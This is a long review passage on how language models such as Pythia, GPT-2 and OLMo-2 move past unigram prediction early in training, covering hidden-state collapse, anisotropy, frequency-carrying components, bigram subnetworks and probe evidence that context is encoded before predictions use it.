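The next analysis covered 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, from step 0 to step 143,000. Almost none of the hidden states in the deeper half of the network were in the working phase at step 256, but the vast majority were by step 512. Pythia has no checkpoint in between, so the change came between about 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens of training. Over the same interval, the tendency of each layer to continue the previous layer's movement fell from about 0.54 to nearly zero.

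Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, but it is hard to know how abrupt the change was from only one training run with no checkpoint inside the interval. A third quantity, the rate at which nearby paths through the layers converge, changed without a jump.

The timing does fit the predictions. The geometry of Pythia-1.4B changed just after Pythia's loss on Belrose and colleagues' random text reached its minimum, so the change seems to happen while the model is leaving the unigram stage. The document dimension also fell sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again late, much as the effective rank did in Li and colleagues' study.

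These results cover only the layers before the last. Song and colleagues excluded the final block's output because it is closely tied to the vocabulary, but the readout uses this output. The transition they found could in principle happen at a different time in the final block's output.

Hidden states from the same document also became more similar early in training, relative to those from other documents. In five trained models, a classifier was better at identifying a token's source document in layers where this similarity was higher. These results suggest but do not establish that Pythia's collapsed hidden states already contained information about each document's topic.

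But the similarity is approximately u / (√d + u), so it rises whenever the dimension d falls, even if distinguishability stays the same. With u = 0.63, the similarity rises from 0.11 to 0.24 when the dimension falls from 27 to 4. Documents also use different words, so their average hidden states would differ even if each state encoded only the current token.

### How much context the hidden states retain

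Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, separated information about the current token from information about the tokens before it. They scaled every hidden state to the same length and compared it with 100 random directions, assigning it mostly to the nearest ones. The entropy of the average assignment measures how widely the hidden states spread. To measure how much information the states contain about a label, such as the current token, they calculated how much lower this entropy is, on average, among states that share the label.

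Suppose that the hidden state at "cabinet" always points in one direction after a singular subject and in another after a plural one, and that both are equally common. Both directions occur equally often among states that share the token "cabinet" or the three tokens "to the cabinet", but only one occurs among states that share the four tokens "key to the cabinet". The fourth token therefore adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information about the direction.

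In OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, most of the information concerned the current token and up to three tokens before it. The smallest model had more information about the current token and less about context than the larger two. Among 47 finished models, those with a larger share of information about local context and a smaller share about the current token alone tended to do better on benchmarks.

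This is consistent with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that smaller models' predictions stay closer to unigrams and bigrams. However, a unigram predictor does not use the current token either, so more information about that token is not a sign of unigram prediction.

Conklin's group also found that the amount of information in OLMo-2 7B's hidden states first grew and then shrank during training, both for the current token alone and for sequences of up to four tokens. The later decrease suggests that the model keeps less detail about exact short sequences as training continues. This could be a late form of context suppression, but some of the lost information may concern the current token, which is part of every sequence.

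OLMo-2 1B went through the growth phase but then fluctuated without compressing its information in the same way. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-1.4B did compress its information, while Pythia-6.9B was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues point out that Pythia was trained on only about 7.5% as much text as OLMo-2 1B, and suggest that the size a model needs depends on how complex its data are. These changes happen over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, so we can infer little from them about the first billion, when Pythia goes through the unigram stage.

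### Why hidden states share directions

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states or embeddings to point in a few shared directions. Researchers often measure it as the average cosine similarity between random pairs, so one large shared component is enough to make this average high. The nearly parallel hidden states early in training are an extreme case, but trained models are often anisotropic too, and researchers disagree about why.

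One explanation is that the softmax makes rare tokens drift. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) traces this idea to Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). The shared push described earlier could produce this drift, because it moves the readout rows of overpredicted tokens away from the mean hidden state. Under Zipf's law, about 91% of a 50,304-token vocabulary occurs less often than it would under a uniform distribution, so most rows move away together at the start of training.

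A token that never occurs keeps moving in that direction, because the softmax never gives it a probability of exactly zero. In models that use the same weights for the embedding and the readout, the input embeddings drift as well. Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the average vector removed nearly all of the anisotropy, as expected if a common drift caused it.

Godey and colleagues argue that rare tokens can't fully explain anisotropy. Models that read and predict characters or bytes have no rare word pieces, but they were also anisotropic, some more so than models with ordinary vocabularies. Byte frequencies are also very uneven, however, and many byte values hardly occur in English text, which weakens this evidence.

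Speech models are a better test. Godey and colleagues found an average similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model they examined. But two of the vision transformers had little or no anisotropy, so attention doesn't inevitably cause it.

Godey and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside attention, where scores are dot products of query and key vectors computed from the hidden states. When they added a large shared vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, the scores usually moved further from zero and attention concentrated on fewer tokens. Across training checkpoints of a BERT-style model, the average query and key vectors came to point in either the same or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. Training may therefore favour shared directions because they help attention select particular tokens, though the checkpoints don't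 show which change causes the other.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (April 2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how closely the vectors of common tokens cluster. They tracked token embeddings across checkpoints after warmup and measured each one's distance from its average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, common tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance. The relationship was much weaker or absent in EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in missing words.

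One theory treats the vectors near a token's usual position as points on a curved surface. At a small distance *t* from that position, the surface departs from a flat one by an amount proportional to *t*². At a distance of 0.1, for example, the departure is about a tenth of the distance moved, depending on the curvature. Because the gradient of a linear layer is proportional to its input, training strengthens the flat directions much faster than the curved ones, and the hidden states may come to depend on a few flat directions.

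Bernas and colleagues found the main directions of variation in hidden states from early checkpoints of models including Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B. The gradient was often at least ten times as strong along these directions as along others, and the difference usually shrank later in training. But this result is partly a product of the method. The gradient of a weight matrix is a product of its inputs and the errors at its outputs, so directions in which the inputs vary more tend to have larger gradients whatever the shape of the loss surface. The "early" checkpoints also covered the first 30% of training, or about 43,000 Pythia steps, far longer than the unigram stage.

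Experimental evidence also links anisotropy to word frequency. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) describes training a small BERT-style model on about 10 million tokens with a modified loss, which gives part of the credit for each correct token to tokens with similar parts of speech. The model therefore learns about rare words from more examples. This reduced both anisotropy and the model's bias, in grammar tests, towards sentences with common words. However, the modified loss also rewards less confident predictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

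These explanations are compatible, since word frequency could create shared directions early in training and attention could then preserve or strengthen them because they are useful. Direct evidence that word frequency creates them would require tracking a language model through its first few hundred steps and changing the token frequencies while keeping the architecture fixed.

### Similar effects with different causes

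Random attention can cause deep transformers to collapse before training, which is usually called rank collapse. In Song and colleagues' random networks, the outcome depended mainly on the size of the initial weights. Networks with small weights mostly moved towards collapse, and those with large weights towards noise. Of the 156 runs, 58 collapsed and 90 ended up on the noisy side.

Pythia's early collapse doesn't seem to be a remnant of its random initial weights. At step 0, 89% of Pythia-1.4B's deeper hidden states lay within the region that trained models occupy, although they were still drifting through it. Training moved them out of this region and then back in. This agrees with the early rise in similarity that Gopalani and Hu found in Pythia.

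Small models can also saturate late in training, meaning that their performance drops and then levels off. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that models with fewer than about 1,000 hidden dimensions tended to develop degenerate hidden states at this stage. They attributed this to the softmax bottleneck, a limit that a narrow hidden state places on the predictions a linear readout can make.

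A one-dimensional example shows how the readout limits a model's predictions. Let the readout rows for three tokens be −1, 0 and 1. If the hidden state is positive, the third token gets the highest logit, and if it is negative, the first does. The middle token can never be the single most probable, even if the hidden state perfectly encodes that it should come next. A real model has hundreds of dimensions, but it has to represent the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens across many different contexts.

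The early collapse happens when the model has barely begun to learn context and its loss is still falling quickly. Late saturation happens after long training and concerns what a narrow readout can express. A late fall in effective rank isn't necessarily harmful, since it coincided with better question answering in the Pythia models with at least a billion parameters. Interpreting effective rank therefore requires knowing the training step and the model's performance.

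### What low rank can and cannot establish

Hidden states with a low effective rank can still carry context in a small component, as can those with high cosine similarity, even though one might expect a low rank if the model ignored context. Suppose 99% of the variance lies along one direction and the remaining 1% along another, which records whether the subject is singular or plural. The effective rank is only 1.06, yet a linear probe could read the subject's number perfectly.

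The readout could also use this information, but only with larger weights. If the second coordinate in the cabinet example were 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 1 or −1, the readout weight would have to be 10.99 instead of 1.099.

Li and colleagues tested how much the main directions matter for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing among the four answers would score about 25%. They removed the directions with the most variance from the hidden states, or kept only those directions:

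| Model | Full hidden states | Top 10 directions removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The models needed almost nothing from the directions that dominate the effective rank to do this task, which is strong evidence against treating variance as a measure of usefulness. The minor directions may be less informative during the early collapse, though, when they might hold mostly random variation. Repeating the test on early checkpoints, with a task simple enough for them, would help show whether this is the case.

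A high effective rank doesn't prove that hidden states encode context. If the hidden state encoded only the current token, and each of 1,000 equally common tokens had its own direction, the effective rank would be almost 1,000. Li and colleagues' sequences end in different tokens, so part of the expansion they found may come from the model learning to distinguish those tokens, which is enough for bigram prediction.

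Conklin and colleagues come closest to removing this problem because they can measure how much information the preceding tokens add once the current token is fixed. But their method can also miss small components. After scaling to the same length, for example, the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) are only 11 degrees apart, so the method would assign them to the random directions in nearly the same way. A more direct test would use Pythia's checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 to compare hidden states with the same current token but different preceding text. It would measure how far apart the states are and whether a probe can distinguish them.

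## Which parts of the model carry frequency and which carry context

Effective rank and cosine similarity describe hidden states as a whole, so they can't show which weights make a model favour common tokens. To find out, researchers remove or alter a single component, such as a bias vector or a neuron, and see how the predictions change. Most of these experiments use fully trained models, and only a few track a component through the first few thousand training steps.

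### A bias towards common words

Just before the readout, GPT-2 rescales the hidden state to a standard size and adds a learned vector, the normalisation bias, which is the same at every position. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi and colleagues removed this bias from trained GPT-2 and BERT models, averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 text sequences, and measured how far the average was from the unigram distribution.

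| Model | KL divergence, with bias → without | Perplexity, with bias → without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 → 0.83 | 19.4 → 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 → 0.34 | 14.6 → 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 → 0.17 | 12.7 → 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 → 0.17 | 11.4 → 12.1 |

A perfect model's average prediction would match the unigram distribution, so a low divergence here does not indicate unigram overfitting. Without the bias, the models gave common words too little probability and rare words too much. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so removing the bias raises the loss by 1.22 nats per token in GPT-2 small but only 0.06 in GPT-2 XL. The small model's preference for common words depends heavily on this bias, a single vector of 768 numbers. Larger models seem to rely more on other weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues leave the reason open.

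The bias has this effect because the readout rows of common words point more in its direction. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a word's frequency and the dot product of its row with the bias was 0.78. This direction also contributes to anisotropy. Removing it from BERT-base's token embeddings lowered their average cosine similarity from 0.15 to 0.09.

In BERT-base, the hidden states were almost at right angles to the bias before the model added it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the hidden states lack the frequency preference until the prediction head adds it. This goes further than the measurement supports, because the overlap was slightly above the 0.03 expected for two random directions in 768 dimensions, and the hidden states could also favour common words along other directions. The result comes from one fully trained BERT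 model and may not apply to GPT-2 or to early training.

### Three places for the same constant

A model can store word frequencies in several places. Split the normalised hidden state, before any bias, into its average *m* and the remainder *d*, as in the earlier calculation. With a normalisation bias *b* and an output bias *c*, the logit is

logit(v) = d · w(v) + [ m · w(v) + b · w(v) + c(v) ]

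None of the three terms in brackets depends on context. They affect the predictions only through their sum, so any of them could supply the frequencies. BERT has all three, while GPT-2 has no output bias. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have neither bias, so the frequencies have to come from the mean hidden state and the readout.

A model with an output bias doesn't necessarily use it much. Removing BERT-base's output bias raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the normalisation bias raised it to 0.39. The Adam optimiser may be part of the reason. When gradients are consistent, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the output bias changes a token's logit by about one learning rate per step. The token's readout row has 768 weights in a model of this size. If the coordinates of the mean hidden state are typically about 0.1 in size, updating the whole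 row changes the logit by about 77 learning rates. The output bias would therefore learn frequencies much more slowly than the readout row, unless researchers initialise it to the right values, as Meister and colleagues did.

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, added an output bias to a recurrent model that carries a single state vector from one token to the next. In a version with 50 million parameters, the bias shortened the mean state by only 6%, although it also learned to favour common function words. Wang suggests the mean state may have other uses, such as keeping the vector's length stable for normalisation. This was a single run of a model that isn't a transformer, but it is a reason to doubt that an output bias would remove the shared component from hidden states.

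In Wang's larger model, with 130 million parameters, the mean state had a length of about 107 and a typical state about 132. The mean therefore made up about two thirds of the squared length, which explains why states 1,500 tokens apart still had a cosine similarity of 0.65. This similarity looked like long memory but mostly reflected a constant preference for words such as "the" and "and". After Wang subtracted each sequence's mean, similarity was 0.31 between neighbouring states and close to zero by 256 tokens.

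An informal experiment with a GPT-2-sized transformer shows how such a constant can form. The model had no output bias, and its readout started at zero. By chance, one of the 768 coordinates of the embedding for "the" started at −3.7, far from zero. Because "the" made up 3.4% of the text, the coordinate's average over all positions was negative.

1. On the first training step, the readout rows of tokens that often follow "the" became negative in this coordinate. Many of these tokens are common everywhere.
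2. On the second step, the feed-forward layers moved hidden states towards the rows of common tokens, which made the coordinate more negative at 98% of positions.
3. The readout then had a shared direction to use in nearly every context, and the two changes reinforced each other.

After 600 steps, a hidden state with all its length in this coordinate produced roughly the unigram distribution. The best single vector, which mainly used this coordinate and two others, had a loss of 7.73 nats, compared with 7.66 for the exact frequencies. The process matches the shared push described earlier, although starting the readout at zero probably made it easier to see.

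Other GPT-2 models develop a similar direction early. *GPT2 is unigram-ist*, a 2024 blog post, describes a search for the vector that best reproduces word frequencies when passed through the readout. For a small GPT-2, the KL divergence from the true frequencies was 11.42 with the untrained readout, 0.15 at step 100 and 0.07 at step 400,000. By step 100, a single fixed vector was enough to produce near-unigram predictions. The test used only the readout, so it doesn't show that the model's own hidden states were close to that vector.

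When the embedding and the readout share weights, the input embeddings can come to encode token frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps. With separate matrices, the lengths of the input embeddings had barely changed from initialization. The shared matrix looked much more like a separate readout, in which vector length increases with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreases somewhat. Hidden states in a model with shared weights may therefore reflect the current token's frequency from the first layer onwards. This is different from a tendency to predict common tokens next.

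### How context overrides the constant

In some large models, a few coordinates of the last hidden state account for much of the preference for common tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs, and found 36 among the 5,120 in Pythia-12B. Setting these to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. With only the 36 left, accuracy was 4.7%, and the model's most common predictions were "the" and "a".

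The outlier coordinates added about 5 to the logit of "the", multiplying its odds by about 148, even when the model predicted a word such as "States". The model still chose "States" because the other coordinates favoured it by a larger margin. Frequency and context therefore add separately to the logits, and a model can fail to express context because the context contribution is still too small to outweigh the constant frequency contribution.

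These specialised coordinates can't explain the unigram stage, because they form too late. At step 500, Pythia-12B had only one, yet it already predicted words such as "the", "that" and "and" too often. They became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them had little effect until even later. The model seems to learn frequencies in a more distributed way and then concentrate them in a few coordinates.

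This also isn't universal, since Macocco and colleagues found a clear link with frequent predictions in only five of eight models. An earlier study, *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022), connected outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to token frequency in the training data. But BERT tended to predict more common words without those coordinates, which is the opposite effect.

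A model can also rely more or less on frequency depending on the context. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia-410M's predictions were closer to the unigram distribution when the model was less certain. They looked for neurons in the last feed-forward layer that raise or lower each logit in proportion to the token's log-frequency. They fixed one neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test while holding the frequency part of the logits constant. For a few neurons, much of the effect disappeared in the second test.

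One of these neurons moved predictions towards the unigram distribution by making common tokens less likely. This can happen if the rest of the model gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. Stolfo and colleagues infer that Pythia-410M does this on average. A preference for common tokens and closeness to the unigram distribution are therefore different measurements, even though they usually increase together.

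### Feed-forward layers and attention

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) built a task that separates what feed-forward layers learn from what attention learns. During training, a trigger token is followed half the time by an answer that varies between sequences and half the time by a filler token that is always the same. A model can predict the filler from the trigger alone, but to predict the answer it has to look at what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence.

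A two-layer transformer learned the filler within the first steps and the answer later. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98. The filler was stored mainly in that layer, and the second attention layer had learned to attend to the answer and ignore the filler. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), models trained on a related task also learned overall bigram statistics faster than they learned the attention mechanism for copying from context.

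Chen's group found a similar division in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Replacing feed-forward weights with a low-rank approximation lowered "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain" to 0.300. The rest of the model evidently already made "Spain" more likely than "the", but the original feed-forward weights reversed that order. "The" is also a valid continuation, as in "the centre of Spain". The example shows that a generic prediction can hide information the model has drawn from the context, but not that this happens during the unigram stage.

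### A neuron that detects German before the model relies on it

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked how detecting context related to using it as Pythia-70M trained. They recorded each neuron's activations on German and English text and found the threshold that best separated the two languages. The most important neuron, in layer 3, reached an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, which is step 3,000 if the numbering starts at zero. F1 combines the share of German text that the neuron detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

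The researchers tested whether the model used the neuron by fixing its activation at the average value for English text and measuring the loss on German.

| Checkpoint | Step, if numbered from zero | Increase in German loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 90,000 | Over 10% |

The neuron distinguished the languages long before the model relied on it. It later helped by directly raising the logits of common German words and by allowing neurons in later layers to complete typical German three-token sequences. The first effect uses both context and frequency, because the neuron responds to the language of the text and promotes words that are common in that language.

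By around checkpoint 10, the model had learned many of the three-token sequences without depending on the neuron. It then gradually came to depend on the neuron, while getting little better at predicting the sequences. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the neuron stops later neurons from responding to similar sequences in other languages. They chose sequences for which the neuron mattered, so the model may not handle most German text this way.

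This is the best example so far of a model detecting something about the text before using it much, but it has three limitations. First, removing one neuron could have little effect even if the model uses the language. At some point in training, 229 neurons had F1 scores of at least 0.85, so others could have supplied the same information. Second, many tokens reveal their language by themselves, so a neuron can detect German without using any earlier words. Third, this all happened after Pythia's loss on random text had passed its low point, so the delay occurred after the unigram stage.

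Most of the 229 neurons detected German well only briefly, peaking around checkpoint 10 and losing much of their accuracy by checkpoint 15. For most of them, removing the neuron alone never had a noticeable effect. Their decline doesn't establish that context was suppressed in the hidden states, because the information may have moved to other neurons or spread over several, leaving German just as easy to detect from the hidden state as a whole.

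### Bigram subnetworks

A finished model still contains a small set of weights that can predict from the current token alone. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for these sets in Pythia and GPT-2 models. They left the trained weights unchanged and learned a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each weight, using the loss

cross-entropy with the bigram distribution + λ × average multiplier

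The first term rewards bigram predictions, and the second rewards switching weights off. During the search, nearly all the multipliers approached 0 or 1, so the result was a list of weights to keep. The embeddings, readout and normalisation weights always stayed in place.

In every model, the surprisals of the best subnetwork correlated with those of a true bigram model at more than 0.95. Accuracy levelled off at about 10 million weights regardless of model size, and smaller subnetworks did almost as well. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings and readout, reached a correlation of 0.959. The full model uses much more context, so its correlation was only 0.632.

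Most of the selected weights were in feed-forward layers, especially the first. A token's embedding identifies the current token, but the vector passed to the readout should point towards the rows for likely next tokens, such as "the" and "a" after "of". To find where this change happens, Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's hidden states back to the token embeddings and forward to the last hidden states, then measured how much each map rotates the vectors.

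In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation between the hidden states and the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees, and reduced the rotation to the final hidden states from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. Much of the change from representing the current token to predicting the next one therefore happens in the first layer. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this change, while random subnetworks of the same size reproduced much less of it.

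Removing the bigram subnetwork from a full model greatly increased its loss and made it repeat a single common token, while removing a random set of weights of the same size had little effect. This suggests that the full model also needs the bigram weights for more complex predictions. The result also fits the evidence that a basic preference for common tokens can come from parts this experiment left intact, such as the readout and the normalisation bias.

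The bigram weights remain after the model's own predictions become less like bigrams. In Pythia-1B, the best bigram subnetworks appeared at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. Later subnetworks needed more weights to reach the same accuracy. The model therefore seems to build on the bigram predictor as it learns context, perhaps reusing some of its weights, rather than replacing it entirely.

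The search can also create a bigram predictor that the model didn't have. When Chang and Bergen kept Pythia-1B's trained embeddings and readout but randomized every other weight, they still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986. Most of the information about bigrams may therefore be in the embeddings and readout, with the selected weights connecting the two. The removal experiments show that the weights matter in the trained model, but Chang and Bergen don't claim that the model makes a bigram prediction in its early layers and then revises it.

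### Abilities that appear and then collapse

If training suppressed context, a model might gain an ability early and then lose it. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar used sets of prompts to look for such losses in a model with 11.5 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Results on most tests of word associations were stable, but scores on three of the eight tests of sentence structure peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in all five training runs.

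| Test | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

Li and Sreedhar then compared the peak and final checkpoints of two further training runs. To find where the end-of-sentence ability had changed, they used activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one forward pass with those from another. Patching the first three layers had the largest effect, at 38.3 percentage points in one training run and 23.3 in the other. The second result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (z = 1.83, compared with 1.96).

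They also removed attention heads one at a time. In each run, one head in the first layer was critical, but it was a different head each time. In the final models, removing some of the heads they tested helped with one test and hurt another. This is evidence against a general decline in the heads, which would be expected to harm every test in the same way. It suggests that heads took on new roles that conflicted with the earlier abilities.

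This fall in accuracy doesn't yet count as context suppression, because accuracy doesn't measure how much earlier tokens influence the model. The full stop is one of the most common tokens, so a model early in training might do well on an end-of-sentence test partly because it predicts full stops too often. Its score could then fall as it learned to use context. If removing an attention head restores some of the lost ability, the head may be passing on information that now favours a different answer, which would mean context still affects the prediction.

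A more convincing case comes from transformers trained on artificial tasks that they can solve using either examples in the context or associations stored in their weights. These models can learn to use the examples first and later rely more on the stored associations, while their loss keeps falling. Varying only the earlier words in each prompt, at the peak and at the end of training, would show whether the story model changes in the same way. Li and Sreedhar present their results as a source of hypotheses from one small model and make no claim about larger ones.

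## Whether context is missing from hidden states or only from predictions

When a model's predictions do not depend on an earlier word, researchers can use a probe or a different readout to check whether the hidden state behind those predictions does. If either method recovers the word's influence, the context was present in the hidden state and the model did not use it.

He and colleagues tried both methods on Pythia checkpoints. They were responding to the common practice of using a model's outputs to date when it learns something, as Chang and Bergen did with surprisal. More recently, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, and placed the start of Pythia's learning of English inflection at or before about 100 million tokens. Dates obtained this way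 also depend on the readout, which is still changing during training.

### One hidden state, two answers

At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's own readout gives "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". He and colleagues then passed the same hidden state through the finished model's readout, which they call a readout swap, and "are" got the higher logit.

Let *w* be the readout row for "are" minus the row for "is". The lead of "are" over "is" is h · w, and its change between two checkpoints splits, as before, into a hidden-state term (Δh · w), a readout term (h · Δw) and a joint term (Δh · Δw). Suppose that only one coordinate matters, and that it grows from 0.1 to 1 in the hidden state and from 0.2 to 2.2 in *w*. The lead rises from 0.02 to 2.2, which raises the probability of "are", counting only the two verbs, from about 0.5 to 0.9. The hidden-state term contributes 0.18 of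 the increase in the lead, the readout term 0.20 and the joint term 1.80, so most of the increase comes from the two changes together. A swap measures only the readout term, so here it would raise the lead from 0.02 to 0.22.

On 320 prompts of this kind, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%. Half the subjects are plural, so always preferring the same verb would give only 50% accuracy. The finished readout must therefore have used information about the subject in the step-1,000 hidden states.

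The gain over the model's own readout is fragile, though. Training can rotate the directions a model uses, so He and colleagues also rotated the finished readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Accuracy then fell to 56.6%. The example illustrates how much a prediction can depend on the readout, but probes at an earlier checkpoint give better evidence of unused context.

### Subject number at step 512

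He and colleagues trained linear probes on the last hidden state to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. They compared the probe's accuracy (availability) with the share of prompts where the model's readout gave the correct verb the higher logit (expression).

Their simplest set combines 20 nouns, each in the singular and the plural, with eight fixed phrases such as "to the cabinet". Each phrase follows as many singular subjects as plural ones, so the probe can't use the last token alone to predict whether the subject is singular or plural and has to rely on context.

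The table gives the results for this set and three others. In one, the nouns in the phrase vary more ("The judge by the street"). In another, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb ("The author that admires the senators"). The last concerns reflexives, as in "Katherine can't help herself".

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, final |
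|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fixed phrase | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, varied phrase | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| Pythia-6.9B, fixed phrase | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, varied phrase | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B, reflexive | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

At step 512, the hidden states encoded the subject's number almost perfectly, but the models chose between the verbs no better than chance. This is direct evidence that hidden states can contain context that isn't reflected in predictions. The models may have been choosing by frequency, since always preferring the more common verb would score 50%, but choosing at random would give the same score.

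The relative clauses are different because 22% is far below chance. Always preferring one verb form should give about 50%, so Pythia-1B's choices probably did depend on context, but in the wrong way. For instance, it may have made the verb agree with a nearer noun.

Swapping readouts between checkpoints suggests that the hidden state had to change as well as the readout. He and colleagues decoded the step-512 states with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, and the best of them scored only 48% or 49% on the fixed and varied phrases. The hidden state seems to have encoded the subject's number along a direction that none of these readouts used to tell the two verbs apart. The model could begin to use the number in its predictions once changes to the hidden state, the readout or both had aligned them.

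The delay was short. Pythia-1B's own readout was already right on 80% of the fixed-phrase prompts at step 1,000, the next checkpoint, so the published checkpoints can't show exactly how long the delay lasted. Reflexives showed no such delay. The probe and the readout improved together, and by step 2,000 the readout was slightly ahead.

Pythia's loss on random text was lowest between steps 64 and 256, then rose until around step 1,000. Step 512 falls within that rise, so these results describe models that were leaving the unigram stage. The German neuron in Pythia-70M showed a similar delay between detection and use, but later in training.

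### What the controls rule out

A linear probe on Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 coordinates but only 320 prompts in the fixed-phrase set, so it could fit almost any labels on the prompts it trains on. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on prompts it hasn't seen, and only when compared with what a probe can achieve without information from the trained model. Besides the probes on the untrained model and on the prompt's tokens alone, He and colleagues used two further controls. One probe gets random numbers in place of hidden states, which shows how well the method does with irrelevant inputs. Another trains on shuffled labels, which shows whether a probe can appear to succeed when there is nothing to learn.

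On the fixed-phrase set, the probes on prompt tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance. The prompt-token probe couldn't tell that "keys" was plural because the researchers tested each noun with a probe that had not seen it in training, and a list of tokens doesn't show that "keys" has anything in common with "books". The hidden states must therefore have represented different plural nouns in a similar way. With shuffled labels, probes scored below 56% on the agreement, name and number tasks.

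The control at step 0 matters most for other tasks, where the untrained model does surprisingly well. These results are for Pythia-6.9B:

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, final | Own readout, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people receives an object | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 86% | 100% | 45% |
| Whether "x is greater than y" is true | 89% | 99% | 51% |

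An untrained network can't compare numbers, so the probe must be doing the comparison itself. The prompts use 1,000 pairs of numbers from 2 to 99, each in both orders, so every number occurs in about 20 pairs and the probe can learn a value for it in each position. To answer "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the probe only needs to subtract the second value from the first and check the sign, which is a linear operation. The hidden state has to preserve which two tokens occurred and in what order, and random weights apparently do this well enough.

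The same explanation could account for the probe's near-perfect score at the end of training. He and colleagues conclude that the number tasks show a lasting gap between probe and readout, but not that the model encodes the comparison.

Some gaps between the probe and the readout on agreement also persist to the end of training. In the finished Pythia-6.9B, the probe was right on every relative-clause prompt of the type in the first table, while the readout was right on 75%. Unused information therefore doesn't always mean that training is incomplete. Comparing two verbs is a narrow test, because the correct verb was never the model's most probable next token on these prompts.

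### When the readout reorganises

To find when the readout changes most, He and colleagues fitted a single dictionary of directions to every token's readout row at 32 checkpoints. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the dictionary has 24,576 directions, called features, and rebuilds each row from a few hundred of them. Each feature remains the same feature throughout training, but its strength and direction can change.

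The researchers then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far features rotate and how much their strengths shift. They added up each kind over a window whose last step is about 3.2 times its first, then took the geometric mean of the six totals, which is high only when several kinds of change coincide. To check whether this overlap was accidental, they repeated the calculation 200 times, each time independently shifting the measures in time.

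In all three Pythia sizes, the window that stood out most ran from step 512 to about step 1,620, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The p-value against the random shifts was 0.005, the lowest the method can give, for the 160-million- and one-billion-parameter models, and 0.04 for the largest. The same window stood out most in 20 of 21 dictionaries fitted with different settings. OLMo-2-7B's score peaked between 1% and 3% of the way through its main training phase, but the peak was not clearly higher than the scores under the random shifts (p = 0.12).

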